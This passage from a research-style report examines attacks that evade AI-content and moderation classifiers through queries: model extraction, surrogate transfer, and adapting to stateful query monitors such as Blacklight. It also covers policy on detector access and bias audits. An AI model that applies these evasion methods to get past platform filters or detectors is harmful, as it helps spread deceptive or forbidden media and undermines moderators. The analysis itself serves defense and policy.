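The attacks described so far use their queries to attack one image. In model extraction, an attacker instead uses queries to build a copy of the target, and can then attack any number of images without further queries. Florian Tramèr and co-authors showed in 2016 that simple classifiers are easy to copy exactly. A linear classifier with n weights and a constant has n + 1 unknowns, and each score gives one equation, so n + 1 suitable queries determine all of them.

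A deep network has millions of weights and no such simple solution, but an approximate copy can be enough. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and co-authors described how to make one using only the target's labels. The attacker submits some inputs, trains a surrogate on the returned labels, uses the surrogate to generate new inputs that should reveal more about the target's decision boundary, and repeats. The attacker then runs an ordinary transfer attack, except that the surrogate was trained on the target's decisions, including its mistakes.

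The exact method works again when a classifier is built on a public backbone. If the operator froze a public ResNet-50 and trained only a linear head, the private part consists of 2,048 weights and a constant. The attacker can compute the backbone's output for any image, so 2,049 exact scores on different images are effectively enough to recover the head. Rounded scores would make the solution less precise, so the attacker would need more of them. If the operator fine-tuned the backbone, the equations no longer hold exactly. Even so, each detailed score from a detector built this way reveals some information about its private part.

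Hybrid attacks combine a surrogate with queries for each image. A transferred image that fails to fool the target may still be closer to the boundary, so it makes a better starting point than a random pattern. In the linear example, a surrogate that is right on 60% of the pixels lets the attacker start at a change of 0.05 per pixel instead of 0.5.

Juuti and colleagues took the attack's direction from a group of public networks, which served as surrogates for the target, and used queries only to check the result. After about 500 queries, this produced an image that Google Cloud Vision gave the attacker's chosen label. They estimate that an earlier attack using queries alone had needed about 20,000, although each figure rests on a single image. They also found it most efficient to switch to a method that needs more queries when one that needs fewer fails. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of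 Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) similarly uses surrogates in label-only attacks. Liu and colleagues caution that surrogates help considerably less when their design differs from the target's, as the transfer results would suggest.

### Does a detector that is 99.9% accurate fail after 1,000 tries?

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, give a much simpler estimate. Someone who repeatedly submits slightly altered versions of the same synthetic media, they write, can defeat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by testing 1,000 variations on average. The number is the mean of a geometric distribution. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of tries up to the first success is

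1/p = 1/0.001 = 1,000

Even under these assumptions, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has only about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes nearly 3,000 tries.

The calculation also treats accuracy as the catch rate, which is the share of synthetic items that the detector labels correctly, but accuracy includes genuine items too. A detector that correctly labels 98% of photographs and 90% of generated images has an accuracy of 94% on an even mix. That would imply about 17 tries, but its catch rate of 90% implies 10. The gap can be much larger when synthetic media are rare. If one upload in 1,000 is synthetic, a detector that labels everything as genuine is 99.9% accurate, yet every synthetic item passes on the first try.

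The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Small variations of one image have nearly the same score, so if the first fails, the others probably will too. In the linear example, random changes of 0.01 per pixel typically move the score by about 0.01. An image that starts 1 above the threshold would practically never pass, however many variations the attacker tried, while one that starts 0.01 above it would pass about one time in six. A detector could have a catch rate of 99.9% because one synthetic image in 1,000 passes immediately and the other 999 never do, in which case the average of 1,000 attempts would not be accurate for any of them.

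So the estimate is probably far too low for an attacker who adds a little random noise to one clearly detectable image. It is more reasonable for an attacker who can generate a new image for each query, because the scores then vary much more. It may well be too high for an attacker who uses each result to choose the next query, since most of the ImageNet images in the tests above needed fewer than 1,000 queries. Leibowicz and colleagues are right that determined attackers can usually defeat a detector they can query without limit, but the detector's accuracy doesn't determine how long that takes.

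### Returning less and answering later

The simplest countermeasure is to return only labels. In 2018 this made attacks need many more queries, and it still prevents an attacker from solving directly for a private linear head. But in the 2026 results, it gives ordinary classifiers little protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

A query limit has to be very low to work by itself. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the attack would still have succeeded on 66% of the images with a limit of 100 queries, and on 39.5% with a limit of 20. A newsroom checking pictures could easily make more than 20 queries in a day. A limit is more useful against model extraction and chosen-label attacks, which need thousands of queries.

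Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that accounts are for sale, and Feng and colleagues consider the cost of extra accounts minimal. Identity checks would raise that cost. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a service that gives approved organisations a fixed number of queries and can withdraw access. In their fictional example, a state agency steals a reporter's login, and the operator notices the sudden traffic and locks the account, but only after the agency has been able to test its material.

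Platforms can also delay their response. Leibowicz and colleagues class immediate removal or labelling as the strongest signal to an attacker, and a delayed response that does not identify the offending item as a weak one. Delay slows an attack most when each query depends on the previous result. For example, halving an interval ten times takes ten days if each result takes a day. Delay slows gradient estimation less, because the attacker can submit all the random patterns for an estimate at once. Delaying the response also leaves harmful content online for longer.

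### When a failed try costs an account

Counting queries makes sense if every query costs the same. On a platform that removes forbidden images, an upload that passes costs almost nothing, while one that the filter catches may lead to a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. They found that at least half of the queries in existing label-only attacks were flagged. Of the 328 queries that RayS needed, 244 were flagged. For HopSkipJump it was 1,789 of 3,591.

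Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, apply this to the social network X. By their figures, X allows 2,400 posts per day and suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. If X allows ten violations and flags half of the attacker's posts, the attacker loses the account after about 20 posts. At that rate, RayS would use up about 25 accounts for a typical image and HopSkipJump about 180.

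An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 positions on a line. Binary search finds it in ten queries, about five of them flagged. The attacker can instead start at the end that passes the filter and move one position at a time until a query is flagged. This takes about 500 queries on average, but only one is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to cut the flagged queries of the RayS attack by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while its unflagged queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. They also evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original RayS needed.

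The trade is much worse for HopSkipJump. Its flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while its unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Salmani and colleagues calculate that such an attack makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the attacker would lose ten accounts to flagged queries but would need about 400 to stay within the daily posting limit. Salmani and colleagues propose dividing each interval unevenly, according to how much more a flagged query counts than an unflagged one. If it counts 1,000 times as much, the weighted query total for ordinary halving is about 2.5 times that of their search.

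*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 critique, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. This objection is strong against the 2023 attacks, but weaker against an attack that often succeeds within 20 queries, since at most 20 queries can be flagged in those cases. However, Liu and colleagues tested labelling services, not services that punish users for forbidden content.

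The defense also depends on penalizing failed attempts. A platform that only labels AI-generated pictures lets an attacker see the detector's result without penalty. But suspending users for failed uploads will also suspend some whose photographs the detector mislabelled.

### Spotting the attack in the query history

Query attacks submit many nearly identical images, a pattern an operator can look for. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes keeping a history of queries and checking each new one for similarity to earlier ones. It also describes how an attacker could respond with "query blinding", which alters each query, for example by rotating or shifting the image, so that it looks less like the others.

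The first detector kept a separate query history for each account, so an attacker with many accounts could avoid it. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a single history for all accounts. Its detector rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints of many parts of the image, and rejects a query whose fingerprints overlap too much with those of an earlier one. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, none of six standard attacks succeeded against it on any of three image datasets. Except in one attack, query blinding barely helped because alterations large enough to avoid detection also spoiled the information the attacker needed.

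Feng and colleagues then used the detector's rejections to learn how different two queries have to be, and kept their queries just far enough apart to avoid rejection. With this change, an NES attack succeeded on all 100 test images from ImageNet, with an average of 10,551 queries. SurFree, a label-only attack, succeeded on 93% with about 1,000 queries. Changing the detector's settings didn't stop the attacks. Feng and colleagues estimated that the additional queries would cost $1 to $18 at the prices of online services.

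Liu and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 by adding random noise to their queries. Their attack succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries, and the Blacklight detector caught none of the attacks. Without the noise, Blacklight detected 76.5% of them, and it detected 95% to 100% of attacks by older methods. The detector therefore still works against attackers who use a standard tool unchanged, but not against those who adapt to it.

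A stricter similarity test would catch more attacks but also reject more legitimate queries, some of which are nearly identical. For example, people repost the same picture with a new crop or caption, and an auditor may submit pairs of faces that differ in one respect. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies such false alarms as a weakness of comparing queries one pair at a time.

Operators can also try to detect model extraction by looking for similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) attributes the success of existing extraction detectors to such queries. But an attacker can copy a linear head with 2,049 unrelated photographs, which contain no near-duplicates. A transfer attack needs only one submission, so there is no earlier query to compare it with.

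## Does withholding the weights reduce evasion?

Attackers who lack a classifier's weights usually do less damage within the same perturbation budget. In the RAID tests, attacks computed on one other detector cut the target's AUROC by about 35% on average, compared with at least 93.7% for white-box attacks. How much evasion an operator prevents in practice also depends on who attacks, what tools they can get, and how long the weights stay secret.

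### From published weights to private use

Leibowicz and colleagues argue for restricting access to detectors of synthetic media. They call the problem the detection dilemma: the more accessible a detector becomes, the easier it is to evade. They developed the argument in workshops with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, machine-learning research and human-rights work, and they distinguish five levels of exposure:

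| Exposure | What outsiders get | Who can still evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The complete trained detector | Anyone able to probe a system and combine existing tools |
| Open queries | Answers to a nearly unlimited number of queries | The same people, after enough tries |
| Published design without weights | A full description, but nothing trained | Groups with their own researchers, data and computing power |
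| Controlled access | Queries for approved users only | An intelligence service that steals a user's login |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that the detector exists | Nobody can probe it, but it misses kinds of fakes it wasn't trained on |

People who can only use a finished app don't appear in the table because they depend on someone else's work. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a researcher trains an image generator against every public detector and publishes it. A student who wants to make funny videos adds the code to a free video editor, which lets a propagandist and a school bully evade those detectors with no skill. If the developers had withheld the weights, the researcher would have had to build her own detectors to train against, and her generator might not have fooled the developers' detectors.

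Publishing a detector's design without its weights probably protects it less than Leibowicz and colleagues thought. They reasoned that few attackers could retrain the detector from its description. But many classifiers are now built on public backbones, and Arakelyan and colleagues found that an attack on the backbone alone was nearly as successful as a white-box attack. A description that names the backbone may therefore give attackers most of the information they need to evade the detector.

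Keeping a detector completely secret does not reduce its ordinary errors. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, the team that ranked first on videos made by Facebook classified about 83% of them correctly. On videos from the platform's users, which nobody had designed to evade detection, it got about 57% right and fell to 905th place. The best team on those videos got about 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

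Leibowicz and colleagues therefore advise operators to aim for "goldilocks exposure", a level between full openness and full secrecy. If operators share too little, fewer researchers will work on detection and most defenders won't get the latest advances. They suggest that a small group of trusted organisations share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, because each use can reveal something to attackers. Journalists and others would get weaker versions through a monitored service with query limits, and could send the most harmful items to better detectors.

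In *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) call this last step "detection on demand". A newsroom without forensic tools sends a suspicious video to an allied group that has them. The newsroom gets an answer without holding a login that someone could steal.

### A release can't be recalled

The operator of a hosted detector can suspend an account, lower the query limit or close the service. It can do none of these things once it has given the trained model to outsiders, and Leibowicz and colleagues point out that it can't know whether the recipients' systems are secure. An operator who is unsure has good reason to start with restricted access, because it can publish the weights later but can't get every copy back once it has.

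Releasing a detector's weights does less harm as the detector ages. Two of the detectors in RAID did slightly worse than guessing on newer images until Eddoubi and colleagues retrained them, so an attacker would have gained little by evading the original versions. However, an attacker can still use old weights as a surrogate for a newer detector, especially if the two share a backbone.

### The case against relying on secrecy

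In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret, and it should be easy to change. Cryptographers still follow this principle. They publish their ciphers and invite outsiders to attack them, and years of failed attacks give people a reason to trust a cipher.

An operator that keeps its classifier private loses this evidence. It may know only that its own staff failed to break the classifier, which is weak evidence that it is robust. Athalye and colleagues broke defenses that had also been tested by the teams that developed them. The operator's records can also be falsely reassuring, because a generated picture that evades the detector is logged as a photograph. A successful attack therefore looks the same as no attack unless someone checks the labels by other means.

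Withholding the weights also slows defensive research. Eddoubi and colleagues had the weights of seven detectors, so they could measure how much white-box attacks degraded them and identify which ones shared weaknesses. For the two commercial detectors, they could report only how often a transfer attack worked. A researcher who wants to find out why a private detector failed, or to train a better version of it, needs the operator's help.

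The people who lose access are often those who need a detector most. Stray and colleagues note that large companies keep some detectors private, while attackers can more easily evade the ones anyone can use. Journalists, courts and civil-society groups are therefore less likely to have the most effective tools, particularly in poorer countries, where fewer of them know someone with better access. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that restrictions could leave those countries with little access unless someone pays for organisations to vet and support local users. They also mention the counterargument that unequal access might still be better than useless detectors everywhere.

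In 2021, the human-rights organisation WITNESS asked journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa about the dilemma. Many leaned towards controlled access through a trusted intermediary, but participants also wanted open tools for the most vulnerable groups. They doubted that outsiders would choose the right intermediaries, since a country's leading media company may have ties to its government.

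Open access to a detector also causes problems when people don't know how to interpret the results. In March 2021, a video appeared in which a detained politician in Myanmar said he had given gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi. His face and voice seemed distorted, and people ran the video through a public detector, which reported with over 90% certainty that it was fake. WITNESS thinks it probably wasn't a deepfake. Nobody had attacked the detector, and publishing its weights wouldn't have helped the people who misread its result.

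### Why weights are not like a key

Leibowicz and colleagues answer the argument against secrecy with the example of fraud prevention, which they say often relies on keeping methods obscure for a time. A bank that published the exact rules it uses to spot stolen cards would probably help thieves more than customers. Secrecy can therefore be useful even if it lasts only six months. But some attackers need very little time to succeed. The paper's fictional bully is satisfied if a fake stays up for a few hours, and its market manipulator needs to fool trading software for only a fraction of a second.

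The comparison with ciphers also fails in a way that supports restriction. Publishing a good cipher does its users almost no harm, because it remains secure as long as the key is secret. An ordinary detector has no equivalent of the key, so attackers who have its weights can evade it almost at will. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason not to trust a classifier whose only protection is secrecy, but it doesn't imply that publishing the weights would be harmless.

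The operator also cannot treat the weights as a cryptographic key. A key is a short random number, so if it leaks, the owner can quickly generate another, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. Replacing leaked weights requires retraining, and if the new classifier uses the same data and backbone, attacks computed on the old one will probably still work.

An approximate copy of a classifier is also far more useful to an attacker than an approximate copy of a cipher key. A key with one wrong digit normally decrypts nothing, but a transfer attack can work with a surrogate model that only roughly resembles the target. Attackers therefore don't need to steal the weights if they can train a similar model.

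Supporters of openness can argue that operators should rely less on secrecy, for example by using adversarial training. That would help, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and many attacks still succeed. Supporters of restriction can reply that operators could guard against false assurance by letting selected outsiders test the classifier without publishing it. This addresses much of the concern if the testers are free to report what they find, though a few invited testers may miss an attack that a larger group would find.

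### A hypothetical calculation

The benefit of withholding weights depends heavily on who the attackers are. As a hypothetical example, suppose unskilled people make 80% of attempts to evade a detector and skilled people make the other 20%.

If the weights are public and someone has released a ready-made tool, everyone succeeds 90% of the time. If the operator withholds the weights, unskilled people succeed on 15% of attempts and skilled people on 60%. The overall success rate is then

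0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24

or 24%. Now suppose that the skilled attackers share a tool for transfer attacks that works as well for everyone as it does for them. The overall rate rises to 60%. For 1,000 attempts, the results are:

| Situation | Successes by unskilled people (800 attempts) | Successes by skilled people (200 attempts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights and a ready-made tool | 720 | 180 | 900 |
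| Withheld weights | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Withheld weights and a shared transfer tool | 480 | 120 | 600 |

Withholding the weights prevents 660 of the 900 successes in the second row but only 300 in the third. Most of the protection in the second row exists because unskilled people lack a good tool, which a single person could provide. If a share s of unskilled people use the tool, the overall success rate is 0.24 + 0.36s, or 42% if half of them use it.

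Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit of withholding the weights. Suppose each person tries three different pictures, each with an independent chance of getting through, and needs only one to succeed. Then 99.9% of people succeed with public weights, about 50% with withheld weights, and about 94% with the shared tool. An operator who wants to keep most fakes off a platform may still value the reduction, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about one damaging picture.

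Laboratory studies have measured some of these quantities. A 90% success rate with the weights is plausible for an undefended detector and may be too low. The 60% rate for skilled attackers without the weights lies between RAID's results for two commercial detectors. Of the generated images that each detector had recognised, the attack got 100% past Sightengine and a net 27% past Hive.

The 15% figure for unskilled people would be too low for both services. Both missed at least a third of the generated images before any attack, so someone who submitted such images unchanged would already have succeeded more than 15% of the time. Withholding the weights can't prevent those errors, so there is less evasion left for it to prevent.

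There seem to be no good measurements of how many real evasion attempts come from skilled attackers, how often skilled and unskilled attackers succeed, or how quickly tools spread between the two groups. The phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues describe suggests that simple methods are common, but it examined only samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it doesn't show the overall mix of attackers.

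The example also assumes 1,000 attempts in every situation. An easy public tool could attract more people, or many could ignore it. Leibowicz and colleagues expect that their propagandist and bully would often keep using the software they already have. We can be fairly confident that withholding weights makes individual attacks harder, but without field data we can't be confident that it cuts total evasion by any particular amount.

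### How secret weights get out

Stray and colleagues warn that a detector can reach attackers even if the operator gives it only to trusted organisations, because people can copy software and break into accounts. Someone with a copied model can use it indefinitely, whereas someone with a stolen login can send queries only until the operator notices. The risk of a leak grows with each organisation that holds a copy.

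Restricted weights can leak quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. A detector's weights could leak the same way, since they are also a file, and usually a much smaller one.

Operators also give away the weights when they install a classifier on users' devices. This is often reasonable, because the classifier can then work offline and users don't have to send their photographs to a server. But the device needs the weights to run the classifier, so the device's owner has a copy, even if the operator has made it hard to find. Stray and colleagues note that an attacker can take a downloadable detector apart and test it an unlimited number of times.

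In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photographs uploaded to iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. A neural network on the phone, called NeuralHash, would turn each photograph into a short code. It was supposed to give resized or recompressed copies of an image the same code, so that the system could match them to a list. An evader would try to change a picture slightly so that its code no longer matched, which is similar to evading a classifier, although NeuralHash was not a classifier in the usual sense.

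About two weeks after the announcement, a developer reported that he had found a version of NeuralHash in an existing release of the iPhone's operating system and had rebuilt it to run on an ordinary computer. Within a day, others had produced two unrelated images with the same code, showing that someone could also try to cause false matches. Later that year, academic researchers used the network's gradients to make small alterations to images that changed their codes.

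Apple replied that this was not the final version. It also planned to check matches with a second network on its own servers, and to have people review an account only after about 30 matches. The second network would have made deliberate false matches harder to produce, because an attacker could not inspect it. But it would not have caught an image that evaded the check on the phone, since it would have examined only images that had already matched.

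Having the network on phones also let outsiders check it. Apple said that security researchers could inspect the code on the device to verify that it behaved as described. Outside researchers found the collisions before the system was in use. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, after wide criticism of its effects on privacy, so the extraction can't fully explain those decisions.

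### Rules that require public detection tools

Legislators have recently pushed companies towards more public access. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It required each provider to offer a free public tool for checking whether the provider's system had created or altered an image, video or audio recording. The tool had to accept files or links and include a programming interface so that software could query it automatically.

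The original text allowed reasonable limits on access only to address "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of the generative AI system. Because those words refer to the generator and not the detection tool, it was unclear whether a provider could restrict someone who was using the tool to practise evasion.

An amendment in October 2025 moved the Act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. Less than two months after the new start date, the state rewrote the Act through SB 1000, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, and which took effect immediately, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The law now covers providers of any size whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California, but exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. Providers must still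 offer a free public tool, but they may direct people to a qualifying third party's tool instead of running their own.

An earlier version of the bill would have addressed the gap in the access rules. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a May analysis by the California Senate Office of Floor Analyses, describes a clause allowing reasonable limits to prevent malicious misuse of the tool itself. Lawmakers amended the bill again before passing it, so the enacted wording may differ.

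The law requires access to a tool's results, not its weights. SB 1000 also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is a more accurate name. Providers must embed hidden information in their output, including the name of the system and the date, and the tool reads that information. The classifiers in RAID instead look for traces that a generator leaves unintentionally. The news site TechInformed pointed out when the original Act took effect that the required tool is narrower than a general detector, since it has to recognise only the provider's own output.

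Someone who wants to evade such a tool can try to remove the hidden information, then use the tool to check whether they succeeded. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that screenshots, compression and image editors can remove watermarks fairly easily. It also describes the opposite attack, in which someone passes a real picture through a generator that returns it almost unchanged but with a watermark. The tool would then indicate that the picture came from an AI system.

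The Act's privacy rules may make such attacks harder to spot. The original text barred providers from collecting personal information from the tool's users, with a narrow exception for feedback, and from keeping submitted content longer than necessary. The June version of SB 1000 kept similar restrictions. These protect people such as a journalist checking a sensitive video, but an operator needs some record of past queries to find an attacker among them, and it can't easily ban someone it can't identify. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained to the Assembly committee that the bill restricted the operational data that providers need to maintain their tools.

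The European Union has taken a similar approach. On June 10, 2026, it published the final version of a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents the code as practical help with legal duties that apply from August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, companies that sign the code must give users, researchers and businesses that deploy their AI systems a way to detect the systems' output. Detection is normally free, but smaller providers may charge if it is expensive to run.

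The law firm Freshfields says that a provider must either host the detection tool within the EU or make one that people can run locally. A local tool is better for privacy because nobody has to upload the content. But like a detector on a phone, it also gives attackers a copy they can take apart and test without limit.

The code leaves forensic detection optional. Forensic detection means identifying AI-generated content that no longer carries its mark, as the RAID classifiers try to do. Slaughter and May report that the code describes these methods as too immature to meet the legal quality requirements. The European rules therefore don't require operators of such classifiers to publish their weights or even to answer queries from the public.

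### How operators grant access in 2026

The rules have made open queries the normal form of access for tools that recognise a provider's own output. Google had already begun to move in this direction. In May 2025, it introduced a detector for its SynthID watermark and invited journalists and researchers to join a waiting list, which Leibowicz and colleagues would class as controlled access. In November 2025, it moved to open queries by letting people check images for the watermark in its Gemini app.

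Operators of forensic classifiers still mostly decide what access to give. In 2021, Stray and colleagues found three main arrangements: large companies kept some detectors for their own use, researchers released others as open source, and commercial services sold access to almost any customer. The recent experiments involve the same kinds of access. Academic teams publish detectors that others can download and attack, while companies such as Hive and Sightengine keep their weights private and answer queries.

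An attacker can use the published detectors as surrogates for a commercial one, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with Sightengine. Withholding its weights therefore protects a company less when others have published similar detectors, and the company cannot control whether they do.

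## Can outsiders measure bias by queries alone?

Most commercial detectors have private weights but accept queries. An auditor can measure most kinds of bias with queries alone, by submitting inputs with known labels and comparing the error rates between groups. The harder task is usually collecting enough inputs with reliable labels, and access to the weights wouldn't help with that.

### What counts as bias

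Suppose a university runs a text detector on 1,000 essays from each of two groups of students, A and B. Chatbots wrote half of group A's essays and a tenth of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 500 | 100 |
| AI-written essays that the detector flags | 450 | 90 |
| Student-written essays | 500 | 900 |
| Student-written essays that the detector flags | 10 | 18 |
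| Share of all essays flagged | 46% | 10.8% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged essays that AI wrote | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of each group's essays that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. Here it is 35.2 percentage points, so the detector fails badly. It passes on false positive and false negative rates, where the gaps are both zero. Calibration by group means that essays with the same score are equally likely to be AI-written in every group. When the detector returns only labels, the closest check is the last row of the table. About one flag in 46 is wrong in group A and one in six in group B, so the detector fails this check too.

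These results conflict because the groups differ in how much they use AI. If p is the share of AI-written essays in a group, t the share of them that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Even when t and f are the same in both groups, this share changes with p unless f is zero. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved general theorems of this kind. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares these theorems with its own impossibility result for text detectors.

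An auditor therefore has to choose a measure. If a flag can get a student punished, the gap in false positive rates seems most important, because it compares students who did nothing wrong. Demographic parity is the only one of these measures that doesn't need true labels, but a gap in flag rates may just mean that one group uses chatbots more.

### Languages, generators and cameras

Distributional bias is calculated the same way, but across kinds of input instead of groups of people. Group A could be essays in English and group B essays in Czech. Some comparisons need only half of the table. Comparing cameras involves only false positives, because every image from a camera is a photograph, and comparing image generators involves only false negatives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured the two error rates on different data for this reason.

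*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a commercial text detector called Plagramme on Czech texts. The detector missed 1% of those written by GPT-4o mini and 35% of those written by Llama 3.1, so its overall false negative rate depends on the share of test texts from each model. The rate would be 18% with equal numbers from each, and 4.4% with nine GPT-4o mini texts for every Llama text.

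All of these measures are ratios of counts. To compute them, an auditor needs the inputs, the detector's answers, the true labels and each input's group. Calibration also needs scores. The formulas don't use the weights, so two detectors with different networks have the same measured bias if they give the same answers.

### How many texts an audit needs

Chance will produce some difference between any two groups. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it must provide the evidence. If the presumption is that a detector treats two groups equally, the auditor needs enough texts to show that it doesn't.

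A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. If the groups' true error rates are equal, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time, and if they differ by the amount in question, it should detect this 80% of the time. The number of texts needed in each group is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution. For false positive rates of 1% and 2%,

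n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The texts used to measure false positive rates must all be human-written, because AI-written ones can't produce false positives. Rarer errors need larger samples. Telling a rate of 10% from 20% takes about 200 texts per group, while telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 per group, although the ratio is the same.

Auditing intersecting groups requires more samples. An audit by sex and six skin types has 12 groups, so at 2,300 each it needs 27,600 true negatives, and adding four age bands raises the total to about 110,000. If the auditor samples at random and one group makes up 2% of the population, finding 2,300 of its members takes about 115,000 samples. Testing many groups also raises the risk of a false alarm, where a test shows a difference that doesn't exist. With twelve independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one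 false alarm is 46%.

A small sample with no errors proves little. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts and found no false positives. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would also make no mistakes on 200 such texts about 5% of the time.

Queries cost money as well. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) puts the price of Pangram 4.1 at $376 per 1,000 documents in its tests. At that price, comparing two groups of 2,300 documents each costs about $1,700, and comparing 12 such groups costs about $10,400. Query limits can be a bigger obstacle. At 100 queries a day, the two-group audit would take 46 days. The attack by Liu and colleagues needed only about 20 queries on average to fool commercial image-labelling services, so a limit low enough to slow an attacker would make an audit through an ordinary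 account impractical.

### Face analysis in 2017 and 2018

The best-known audit of this kind needed far fewer inputs because the gaps were so large. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type of each person on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lighter and the three darker types. In April and May 2017, they evaluated the services of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. These were the error rates:

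| Service | Darker-skinned women (about 271) | Darker-skinned men (318) | Lighter-skinned women (296) | Lighter-skinned men (385) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

An audit by skin type alone would have found that Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned people was 12.9%, but would have missed the difference between 6.0% for the men and 20.8% for the women. According to the sample-size formula, detecting a gap as wide as IBM's between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men would take only about 15 faces per group. The formula is unreliable for samples that small, but a few dozen would have been enough.

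"Gender Shades" defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled "female" that are really men. The numbers fit better if the rate is the share of women whom the service labelled as men. IBM's error rates of 20.3% for women and 5.6% for men then come to about 115 women and 39 men, or 12.1% of the 1,270 faces, which matches the overall rate in the table. The two measures can differ a lot, so the arithmetic is worth checking before comparing audits.

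Photographs from different countries differ in quality, which could have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photographs had similar lighting and poses. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else, so photo quality is an unlikely explanation. The researchers caution that skin colour itself may not be the cause either, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

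IBM also returned a confidence score with each label. The score was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, but only 65.3% of the labels for darker-skinned women were correct. If users read the score as the probability that the label is correct, it was too high for this group and therefore miscalibrated.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the services in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. Public naming probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these faces in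 2017, so we can't tell how much they had improved without it. The named companies also knew about the test set, so some of their progress may have been specific to photographs like these.

### Text detectors and non-native writers

Most audits of text detectors have followed up the claim in the title of *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). In that paper, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

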